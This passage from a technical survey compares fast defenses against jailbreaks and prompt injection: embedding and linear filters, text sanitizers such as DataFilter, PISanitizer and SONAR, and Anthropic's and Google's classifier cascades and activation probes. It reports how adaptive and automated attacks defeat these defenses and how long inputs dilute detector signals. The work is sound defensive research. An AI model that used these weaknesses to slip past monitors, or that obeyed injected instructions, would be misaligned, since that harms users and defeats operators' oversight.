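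Ahmed and colleagues designed Reflex-Guard because they consider existing safeguards too slow. They put the delay of LLM judges and remote moderation services at about 250 to 900 milliseconds per request. A judge is slow because it runs a model with billions of parameters, while a remote service adds 100 to 300 milliseconds of network time. They argue that real-time applications such as voice assistants usually need a response in under 100 milliseconds. A small local filter can meet that limit and keeps users' prompts away from third parties, which matters to hospitals and banks.

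Reflex-Guard meets the limit on typical requests but not on the slowest ones. The median delay was 41 milliseconds with logistic regression, but the 99th percentile was far above 100 milliseconds with every classifier. The comparison with judges is also rough, because Ahmed and colleagues took the judges' delays from earlier papers instead of timing them on the same machine.

Still, the speed gap is probably real, because the small transformer classifiers in the previous section were also much faster than judges. It comes from network size, not from the use of embeddings. Computing the embedding took 35 of the 38 milliseconds in Reflex-Guard's fastest configuration, so an embedding filter takes about as long as any other small transformer. The 100-millisecond limit also matters less where a detector can run alongside the model.

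Ahmed and colleagues combine speed and accuracy in one number by dividing recall, as a percentage, by the base-2 logarithm of one plus the latency in milliseconds. Logistic regression scores 16.8 and Llama Guard 2, a judge from Meta, scores 11.9. The formula ignores false alarms, so a filter that blocked every prompt in one millisecond would score 100.

### PromptScreen: linear classifiers without a GPU

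A filter needs less computation if it doesn't use a transformer. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptScreen, a system whose main filter needs no neural network. The filter converts text to lower case, removes punctuation and common words, and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. It then computes TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are frequent in the prompt but rare in the whole collection. A linear support vector machine (SVM) combines these weights into a score and classifies the prompt by which side of a learned boundary it falls on. The filter works from word counts and discards most of the word order, although the paper calls it semantic.

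Rao and colleagues collected 30,937 prompts, including 18,701 jailbreaks and 2,100 injections, and kept more than 2,000 for testing. The filter classified 93.4% of the test prompts correctly. It blocked 96.5% of attacks, but also 13% of harmless prompts. The 96.5% is the recall on attacks, because "positive" means harmless in their table, but Rao and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the filter rarely blocks harmless prompts. Blocking 13% of harmless prompts is too much for a filter that works alone, but it may be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade, where a detector that needs more compute checks the prompts the filter flags.

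These filters are plausibly fast, but the published timings do little to support that. Rao and colleagues report an average of 47 seconds for a pipeline that includes the SVM, against 450 seconds for one that includes ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google. Both pipelines contain other components, and if these are times per prompt, both are too slow to protect a live application. Reflex-Guard offers better evidence. Its logistic regression, also a linear classifier, added under 3 milliseconds once the embedding was ready. A filter based on word counts skips the embedding, so it should finish in a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

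### Paraphrases, new attacks and harmless look-alikes

An embedding filter catches paraphrases because rewording an attack preserves most of its meaning, so its embedding changes little. Relying on meaning is also the filter's main weakness, because an attack with a new kind of meaning may have no close neighbor in the store and may lie among harmless training examples. For example, an injected request to move a meeting resembles thousands of ordinary emails.

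Averaging also causes problems in long texts. If 20 of 500 tokens belong to an injection, they make up only 4% of the average, so the embedding mostly reflects the harmless text. Scoring shorter passages separately reduces this effect but requires more computation.

PromptScreen's results suggest that a store of known attacks can add little. The system combines the store with the SVM and a pair of transformer classifiers. The pair blocked 50.62% of attacks both with and without the store. The SVM alone blocked 96.5%, and adding the pair and the store left that figure unchanged. If these results cover the same attacks, as the matching numbers suggest, the store caught nothing that the other components missed. Its threshold may have been too strict, but Rao and colleagues do not report the value they used.

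Reflex-Guard allows a fairer comparison because all seven classifiers used the same embeddings and training data. K-nearest neighbors, the classifier most like a store of known attacks, missed 14% of harmful prompts, while logistic regression missed 5%. K-nearest neighbors had the highest precision of the seven, so a close match to known attacks was good evidence of harm, but many harmful prompts had no such match.

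Harmless text about security scores high, as paraphrases do, because embeddings strongly capture a text's subject, and a lesson on prompt injection has the same subject as a prompt injection. Whether the text gives the model an order or discusses one may change the embedding only slightly. Sentra-Guard tries to correct for this by storing safe examples too. After reviewers labelled the "bomb calorimeter" prompt harmless, similar questions could match a safe example, which helps with mistakes the reviewers have already found.

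### The same embeddings under four test conditions

In a May 2026 study, Akinrele and Gowda tested these weaknesses directly. Their embedding detector applies logistic regression to embeddings from the same model that Reflex-Guard uses. They compared it with detectors based on word counts, word counts plus rules, and fine-tuned transformers. The rules detect structural signs of an attack, such as attempts to override earlier instructions, imitate system messages or give the model a new role.

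Each detector was trained on 694 prompts and evaluated on four tests. The first used prompts similar to the training data. The second, a broad test, mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions from new sources. The third, a standard injection test, used 3,986 prompts from a public benchmark. The fourth, the look-alike test described earlier, paired injections with harmless sentences that contain attack vocabulary. The table gives recall at a 1% FPR, averaged over three training runs.

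| Test | Word counts | Word counts and rules | Embeddings | DeBERTa transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 28% | 29% | 51% | 74% |
| Broad test | 11% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| Standard injections | 4% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Look-alikes | 23% | 1% | 1% | 35% |

Embeddings beat word counts on the first three tests but found almost none of the attacks among the look-alikes. Their AUC there was 0.65, not far above guessing, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem. The small training set probably hurt the results, and 26,000 prompts like Reflex-Guard's might have helped. But to learn to separate an attack from a sentence about attacks, a classifier would need many harmless examples with attack vocabulary, not just more harmful requests and everyday questions.

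The transformer did best at this FPR on all four tests, presumably because fine-tuning can change how the network represents a text, while an embedding filter's representations are fixed. But its lead on the look-alikes is uncertain, because its recall had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between training runs.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On standard injections, embeddings had a higher macro-F1 than the transformer (0.72 against 0.64), but the transformer did better at a 1% FPR. The Protect AI detector, which Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on the same test and only 0.45 on the look-alikes. They conclude that no type of detector is best everywhere, and that operators should choose by testing detectors on the attacks they expect, at the FPR they can tolerate.

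Structural rules helped most when Akinrele and Gowda combined them with RoBERTa, another fine-tuned transformer. On the look-alikes, adding the rules raised RoBERTa's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 11% to 28%, but lowered its macro-F1 from 0.64 to 0.61. A reviewer can also see from the rules which suspicious pattern a prompt contains, which isn't possible from the 384 numbers in an embedding.

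## Sanitizers that remove injected text: DataFilter, PISanitizer and SONAR

A sanitizer that removes injected text has a harder job than a detector, which only has to decide whether a text contains an injection. The sanitizer must find where the attacker's words begin and end, delete them, and leave a text that the protected model can still use. Any injected words it misses may still work as an instruction, and if it deletes too much, the user may lose the paragraph that held the answer.

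Removing injected text is useful because blocking the whole input can also help an attacker. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that detection alone does not recover the clean data, so the application cannot finish its task. Anyone who can add a sentence to a shared document can then stop an assistant from reading it. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a system that discards a 50-page financial report because of one planted sentence.

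Harmless instructions are as much of a problem for removal as for detection. For example, one email in AgentDojo contains a to-do list that a remover should leave in place.

### DataFilter: writing out a clean copy

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to copy a text without its injection. The filter receives the user's instruction and the untrusted text, then writes a cleaned copy one token at a time. The protected model works from that copy. It can be any model, including one available only as a paid service.

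The training data came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, about 19,000 of which come with a text to work on. Each of these texts appears once unchanged and three times with an instruction from another example planted in it, using three common attack styles. The correct output is always the clean text, without any planted instruction. Training minimizes −log p(clean text | instruction, received text), which is small when the filter assigns high probability to every token of the clean text.

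Early versions of the filter, which is a language model, had difficulty copying text. After deleting an injection, they sometimes invented the rest of the document, because their original training had taught them to continue text. Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of some training texts so that the filter learned to stop abruptly when its input did. Other early versions repeated the text endlessly, which the researchers fixed by adding a new end marker. They also put 60% of the injections at random positions, because a filter that saw them only at the end might learn just to trim endings.

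The user's instruction helps the filter recognize harmless commands. A version that Wang and colleagues trained without the instruction stopped every AgentDojo attack but also deleted many commands that belonged in the text.

The finished filter did well on fixed attacks. With GPT-4o, it reduced the success rate of the most effective AgentDojo attack from 42.5% to zero, and none of the four attacks exceeded 1.2%. On SEP, a benchmark of everyday instructions with others planted among them, the most effective of six attacks on an unprotected Llama model succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the filter was used.

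Under attack, removing injected text let the agent complete more tasks than blocking did. With no attack present, the agent completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks with DataFilter and 81.4% without it. Under the most effective attack, it completed 72.4% with DataFilter, 45.8% with no defense and 38.7% with Prompt Guard 2.

### Why writing text out is slow

A language model can read all the tokens of a text in parallel because they are available from the start. It has to write one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it and needs its own pass through the network. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a sanitizer that copies out a 5,000-token page takes 50 seconds, even if there is nothing to remove. An agent that reads ten such pages would wait more than eight minutes.

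Wang and colleagues estimate a far smaller delay of 0.53 seconds per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o (a 17.5% increase) and 0.57 seconds with the slower GPT-5.1 (4%). But they calculated these figures from the published speeds of commercial services and did not time the filter. A service that generates 100 tokens a second produces only about 50 in half a second, so the estimate must rest on short outputs, a much faster service or both.

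Measured delays are longer. Datta and colleagues timed DataFilter at 0.54 to 0.67 seconds per text on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU, with texts averaging only two to ten sentences. Liu and colleagues found that DataFilter more than tripled the running time of longer agent tasks.

Splitting the text and copying the pieces in parallel shortens the wait. Ten pieces of 500 tokens would take 5 seconds, although the total computation would not fall. When a tool returns structured data, DataFilter already cleans each field separately and then reassembles the structure, because a copy with one missing bracket could be unreadable to the next program. The drawback, as with a detector that scans a document in windows, is that the filter processes each piece without the context of the others.

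### Quoting or locating the injection

A model can also write out only the part to delete. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes prompting a general-purpose model to detect whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to quote it. An ordinary program then deletes the closest match in the text. The model writes only a word or two if the text is clean, and generating the quote for a 50-token injection takes about half a second at the assumed speed, regardless of the document's length.

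PromptArmor's results depend heavily on the model it uses. On AgentDojo, it missed 0.13% of injections and flagged 0.56% of harmless texts with GPT-4.1, compared with 15.7% and 11.2% with the older GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues found more weaknesses in a GPT-4.1 version, which they built themselves because no code was available. They tested it on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, where the plainer of two attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time against PromptArmor and 2.0% against DataFilter. On AgentDojo without attacks, PromptArmor sometimes removed harmless content, which lowered the agent's task completion rate to 72.2%.

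*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a detector to search for the injection. It splits the text into short segments and finds the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags. The last segment of that stretch should contain part of the injected instruction. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds this segment among 64 with about six detector calls. The method then sets the segment aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

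An injection may also include its own data, such as a sentence for the model to classify. Detectors tend to miss this data because it contains no instruction. PromptLocate looks for it after each instruction it finds. A small language model computes the probability of the text that follows a suspicious passage, both with and without that passage. If the probability is higher without the passage, the passage was probably injected.

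The detector is a version of DataSentinel, which was trained against an adapting attacker. When it checked segments individually, it missed 63% of those containing injected text. The search still located injections accurately because it gave the detector each segment together with all the text before it. Removing the injected text cut attack success from 65% to zero in AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 92% to 5% in its Slack tasks.

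But PromptLocate is slow. It needed about 10 seconds for a 76-word text and 22 seconds for a 356-word text on an RTX A5000, a modest workstation GPU. It averaged 5.8 seconds on an H100. Jia and colleagues intended it only for texts that a detector has already flagged, which are normally few. Even for those texts, the delay would be too long in an application that must respond immediately.

### PISanitizer: deleting what draws attention

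An injection succeeds only if a model follows it, and a model that follows an instruction gives weight to its tokens. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find injected text. It lets a helper model follow any instructions in the text, with nothing acting on the output, and deletes the words that influenced that output.

1. The helper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the untrusted text with an order to do anything the text asks. It writes a single token.
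2. A program reads how much attention that token gives to each token of the text. The helper has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side), so there are 1,024 weights for every token. The program averages the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average.
3. It smooths these scores along the text, so that a run of high scores stands out more than an isolated one. It then finds the peaks and merges any that are fewer than ten tokens apart.
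4. It takes the group with the highest score and deletes it if that score exceeds 0.01. The whole procedure then repeats on the shortened text, up to five times, in case the attacker planted several instructions.

In symbols, the score of token *k* is

s(k) = max over layers *l* of [ (1 ÷ H) × Σ a(k, l, h) ]

where H is the number of heads and a(k, l, h) is the weight from head *h* of layer *l*. Taking the maximum matters because many layers carry no useful signal. Suppose a token averages 0.032 in one layer and zero in the other 31. Its average over all layers is 0.001, which is below the threshold, but its maximum is 0.032.

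The helper never receives the user's task. When Geng and colleagues replaced the general instruction with the user's question, the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several documents, fell from 0.59 to 0.42 even without an attack. The helper then attended to the passages that answered the question, and the program deleted them.

In the main test, Geng and colleagues ran 100 examples from each of six collections in LongBench, a benchmark whose prompts run from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The attack in this table combines several standard tricks, and its success rate is an average over the six collections. The scores and times are for texts without an attack, and the times cover the whole run, including the protected model's answer. Passage retrieval means identifying which of 30 paragraphs a summary describes.

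| Defense | Attack success | HotpotQA score | Passage retrieval score | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 9.6 s |
| PromptArmor | 56% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 10.8 s |
| PromptLocate | 1% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 761 s |
| DataFilter | 21% | 0.48 | 0.33 | 15.9 s |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 10.1 s |

PISanitizer did best on every measure except the two scores, where it tied with PromptArmor. It deleted fewer than one token on average from a clean text. It deleted 90% of the injected tokens from attacked texts, and the fragments it left rarely worked as attacks. About one in five deleted tokens was harmless, which mattered most for code. The score for completing the next line of a program was 0.42 without an attack and 0.37 after PISanitizer cleaned an attacked file.

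The delay was 0.6 seconds on clean texts and 2.0 seconds on attacked ones, probably because every deletion triggers another pass. Geng and colleagues report an average of 1.8 seconds for the cleaning step alone on an H100. That is short compared with the time it takes to copy the document, but long for a voice assistant.

DataFilter's figures suggest that it did not copy these documents in full. Reproducing even 4,000 tokens, the shortest length in the benchmark, would have required writing about 250 tokens a second for the entire 15.9 seconds. It probably stopped early, which would explain the passage retrieval score, since a model can't pick out a paragraph that is missing from its copy. PromptLocate lost text for another reason. The standard DataSentinel flagged every clean document in this test, and if PromptLocate's version did much the same, PromptLocate searched for injections that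 were not there.

PISanitizer deletes useful instructions as readily as planted ones. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 48% to 3%, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 82% to 71%. DataFilter lowered that share by only two points on the same benchmark. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 tasks that PISanitizer had spoiled and found that 11 depended on an instruction in the text. One involved a bill that asked for payment to a particular bank account. Even a person would need outside information to check whether the account belonged to the right company. Geng and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such payments. Their method also leaves in place false statements that contain no instruction, such as a claim that a bad software package is the best one.

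Zhong and colleagues use attention differently in their system, Rennervate. They train a small classifier on a dataset of 100,000 injections to label each token as injected or not, using attention weights from the protected model as it responds. Developers can therefore use Rennervate only with models whose attention weights they can read, whereas PISanitizer's helper can clean text for a closed model such as GPT-5.

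### SONAR: pruning sentences that conflict with the task

Datta and colleagues also avoid writing text, and their system, SONAR, doesn't need a large language model. It relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A DeBERTa network with 184 million parameters, from the same family as Prompt Guard 2, gives a probability for each of the three. SONAR combines two of them into an alignment score:

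align(u, v) = P(u supports v) − P(u contradicts v)

SONAR splits the untrusted text into sentences and computes two numbers for each: *a*, the alignment from the user's instruction to the sentence, and *c*, the probability that the sentence contradicts the instruction. For example, a request to summarize a report neither supports nor contradicts a sentence about rising revenue, so *a* is near zero and *c* is low. A command to do something else should give a negative *a* and a higher *c*.

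What counts as high varies between documents, so SONAR measures each sentence against the rest of its own text. It converts both numbers to z-scores, which count standard deviations from the average, and adds them:

q = z(c) + z(−a)

Suppose *c* is 0.01 for nine sentences and 0.20 for the tenth. The average is 0.029 and the standard deviation is 0.057, so the tenth sentence has a z-score of 3.0, even though a contradiction probability of 0.20 is low. SONAR flags any sentence whose *q* is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, along with any sentence the network classifies as a command.

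An injection often runs over several sentences, so SONAR treats the flagged sentences as starting points, called seeds. It first adds neighboring sentences that align unusually poorly with the user's instruction and deletes everything between the first and last of them. It then links neighboring sentences in a graph when one strongly supports the other, and also deletes sentences within two strong links of a seed. This can catch neutral-looking filler that belongs to the attack. When Datta and colleagues deleted only the seeds, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% against the full system.

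If no sentence qualifies as a seed, SONAR takes the most suspicious one anyway, so a clean text of two or more sentences always loses something. This rule probably affected the test results more than Datta and colleagues suggest. Among *n* values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. For three sentences the limit is 1.41, so the threshold of 1.5 can't flag anything in a text that short. The main test used 208 texts from the AlpacaFarm benchmark, which averaged 2.2 sentences before an attack and 3.2 after the simplest attack. Datta and colleagues got identical results when they varied their thresholds. They attribute this to a wide gap between the scores of harmless and injected sentences, but for many of these texts the threshold may have had no effect.

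In that test, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 66% to 87% of the time without a defense and less than 2% of the time with SONAR. When there was no attack, SONAR lowered the model's task fidelity from 95.9% to 90.9%. A language model assigns this score based on whether the answer addresses the user's task, not whether it is factually correct, so removing a legitimate sentence could do more damage than the five-point drop indicates.

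A second benchmark, BIPIA, is a better test because its planted tasks are more varied and can appear anywhere in the text.

| Task | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DataFilter | Attack success, SONAR | Fidelity, DataFilter | Fidelity, SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 22.5% | 2.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Questions | 26.5% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Summaries | 32.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 69.3% |
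| Code | 83.0% | 40.5% | 15.0% | 37.0% | 44.7% |

DataFilter did much worse here than in its developers' tests. One reason may be the scoring, since Datta and colleagues counted any trace of the planted task as a successful attack and told the judging model to count doubtful cases too. The planted tasks also differ from the ones DataFilter was trained on. SONAR had the most trouble with code, which does not divide into sentences.

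SONAR took 42 milliseconds on clean AlpacaFarm texts and an average of up to 325 milliseconds on the most complex attacks. DataFilter took more than half a second on the same GPU. PromptArmor, with an 8-billion-parameter model in place of GPT-4.1, took 130 to 350 milliseconds. But these texts are short, and SONAR makes more comparisons as the number of sentences grows. A page of 5,000 tokens might have 250 sentences. Comparing each sentence with the instruction and with its neighbors, in both directions, takes about 1,000 comparisons before any extra checks. At 19 milliseconds a sentence, the rate for clean texts, the page would take almost 5 seconds. The actual time should be lower because a GPU can process many comparisons together, but Datta and colleagues did not time long documents.

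### How the removers fare against adaptive attackers

All the attacks described so far were fixed in advance. The developers of four systems also tested attacks tailored to the defense. The figures for PromptLocate are average scores on the attacker's task, which are close to success rates.

| System and type of attack | Success without defense | Success with defense |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter, hand-written | 16–78% | 0–1% |
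| DataFilter, automated search | 100% | 83% |
| PISanitizer, four hand-written | 35–82% | 0–4% |
| PISanitizer, two computed from the model's parameters | 62% | 0–4% |
| PromptLocate, eight of several types | 14–45% | 3–9% |
| SONAR, three of several types | Not given | 0–2.4% |

DataFilter looks by far the weakest, but it was also tested against by far the strongest attacks. In the automated search, a leading language model with a large reasoning budget and knowledge of the defense revised the attacks over many rounds. The same search succeeded 93% of the time against PromptArmor and 94% against Prompt Guard 2. Wang and colleagues call this an unrealistic worst case, which is fair for an attacker who gets a single attempt at a private system. It is less reassuring for DataFilter, because anyone can download it and practice attacking it.

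The other systems have not passed an equally hard test in their developers' own papers. PISanitizer's strongest attackers could read the helper model's parameters, but they worked on one dataset with one kind of planted task and stopped after 500 steps. Geng and colleagues also found it hard to make an attack both effective and inconspicuous, which may reflect a strength of the method or a limit of the search they used. The computed attack on SONAR targeted only one of the scores that can flag a sentence, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better. For PromptLocate, Jia and colleagues assumed that a detector had already flagged the text, so an attack that gets past the detector never reaches the part they tested.

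Later studies give reason to doubt the low figures. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defenses on a small open model. The most successful fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *PISmith* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, then tested it on defenses including DataFilter and PromptArmor. None of the defenses both stopped the attacks and preserved the protected model's performance on its tasks.

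## Constitutional Classifiers: how Anthropic cut the cost of screening

DataFilter, PromptArmor and PISanitizer are slow and expensive because they all run a language model over every incoming text. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest evidence that better engineering can reduce this expense. Anthropic reports that its 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute used by the model it protected, and that a redesign in January 2026 added only about 1%. Testers also found the redesigned system harder to break.

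These classifiers screen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, for requests and answers that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They don't screen for prompt injections, so an injected request to move a meeting would pass. The methods for saving computation should also work for injection detectors, since they don't depend on what a classifier detects. The accuracy figures apply only to jailbreaks about weapons.

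### The 2025 system

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language about what Claude may and may not help with. For example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write prompts and answers based on the rules, then translated, rephrased and disguised them to add variety. They trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

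Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The paper's large human test used an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. None got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. The cheaper version refused much less ordinary traffic, but the participants never attacked it directly. Anthropic now says that a bounty program for the first generation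 uncovered one universal jailbreak.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, so attackers could make each look harmless alone, even though anyone reading both would see the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in the context of that prompt, in batches of tokens as Claude writes it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier could already do this job.

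The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because a model the size of Haiku now processed both the prompts and the answers. Previously, a smaller model had screened the answers.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack both designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the difference could be due to chance. More encouragingly, the only attack that got the exchange classifier to let through answers to all eight questions took 100 hours of work, while the four that did so against the older design took 27 hours on average.

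### What a cascade costs

To recover the extra cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. Suppose a first detector costs c₁ per exchange and reads everything, and passes a fraction p to a second detector that costs c₂. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + p × c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first model cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model's cost, c₂, is 1, the total cost is C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half the cost of running the second model on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of the total, as the paper reports.

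The cascade as a whole cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, mostly because its second stage used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran more efficiently. Those two changes cut that stage's cost by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself. The formula predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

In a cascade, if the first stage wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the operator pays for a second reading, but the user still gets an answer. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

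An attack that the cheaper, weaker first stage misses gets past the whole system, because the second stage only checks what the first one flags. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Improving the second stage could raise that to at most 95%.

Tests on a fixed set of attacks can hide this weakness. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that some cascades slightly outperformed their second stage alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks. The study warns that this advantage may not last once attackers target the first stage.

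In the bounty program, the cascade was about as robust as the exchange classifier. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and no single attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Reusing the model's own computation

In this formula, most of the room for further savings is in the cost of the first stage itself. Halving the share of traffic that the first stage passes on would lower C only from 0.433 to 0.383, while eliminating the first stage's cost would lower it to 0.1.

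An activation probe adds almost no computation because it reuses work Claude has already done. As Claude processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, whereas a separate classifier has to compute its own activations from the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with two open Google models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

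The probe produces a score for every token, and a single high score can stop an answer. In an answer of 2,000 tokens, one odd word could then trigger a refusal. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of the latest 16 scores:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)] ÷ 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 6. The 6 alone would convert to a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average is −3.4, which converts to about 3%. A consistently harmful passage still stands out, since 16 tokens that each score 3 have an average of 3 and a probability of 95%. More attacks get through when the window is shorter or longer than 16 tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

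Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, which creates another problem. If two conversations share an innocent opening and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss function would push the opening's score toward 50%, because it appears once under each label. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's error by e^z̄, so that tokens with high scores count most. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harmful part begins. Removing either the weighting or the averaging let more attacks through, and removing both let the most through.

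On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks through. It did better than the cascade's first-stage model and almost as well as the second stage, which uses much more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The mistakes of the probe and the second-stage classifier overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with the second stage worked better than using either alone.

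### The redesigned system

In the final design, a probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
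|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives C = 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.433. The measured reduction was also about eightfold. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is for the final system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's figure of about 1% extra computation applies when the system protects Claude Opus 4, a large model. The share would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run.

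Most of the drop in refusals came before the redesign. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but in the new comparison the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Still, 0.05% is very low for a detector. At a million inputs a day, it would mean about 500 refusals.

That figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, which the system scored without blocking anything. It averages over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology. Researchers in those fields probably get far more refusals. The figure also doesn't describe Anthropic's later safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut biology blocks on a newer model by about 85% because too many were false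 positives.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. One vulnerability is too few to show that this design is safer than the first cascade, which testers attacked almost three times as often. Bounty hunters had also found no universal jailbreak in that cascade, but outside experts later found one. There is stronger evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps. The three designs that do this had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the design that doesn't, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

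### Computing cost and waiting time

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report how much computation screening takes, but not how much delay it adds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain how each design affects delay. An ordinary probe adds essentially none, because its score is ready as soon as the model has processed the text. A small separate classifier can read the prompt alongside the model, but when it checks an answer, it lags behind the model by at least the time of one pass through its own network.

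In a cascade, users wait for the second stage only on the exchanges that reach it, which are 5.5% of the total, or about one in 18. A long agent task will probably include at least one such wait.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google has also put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the prompts but not the answers. They were trained on short prompts, and the hardest test used prompts that included whole codebases and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

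A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so an attack affects the average less as the prompt gets longer. Embedding filters have the same problem. A 100-token harmful request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but a long prompt can still dilute them. Suppose each of the 100 harmful tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. Together they make up 67% of the weighted average in a 5,000-token prompt, but only about 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

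Kramár and colleagues therefore computed the weighted average over only ten tokens at a time and used the highest result as the score for the whole prompt. Even a large amount of surrounding code can't dilute the score of the window that contains the request. This table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as an LLM judge.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
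|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
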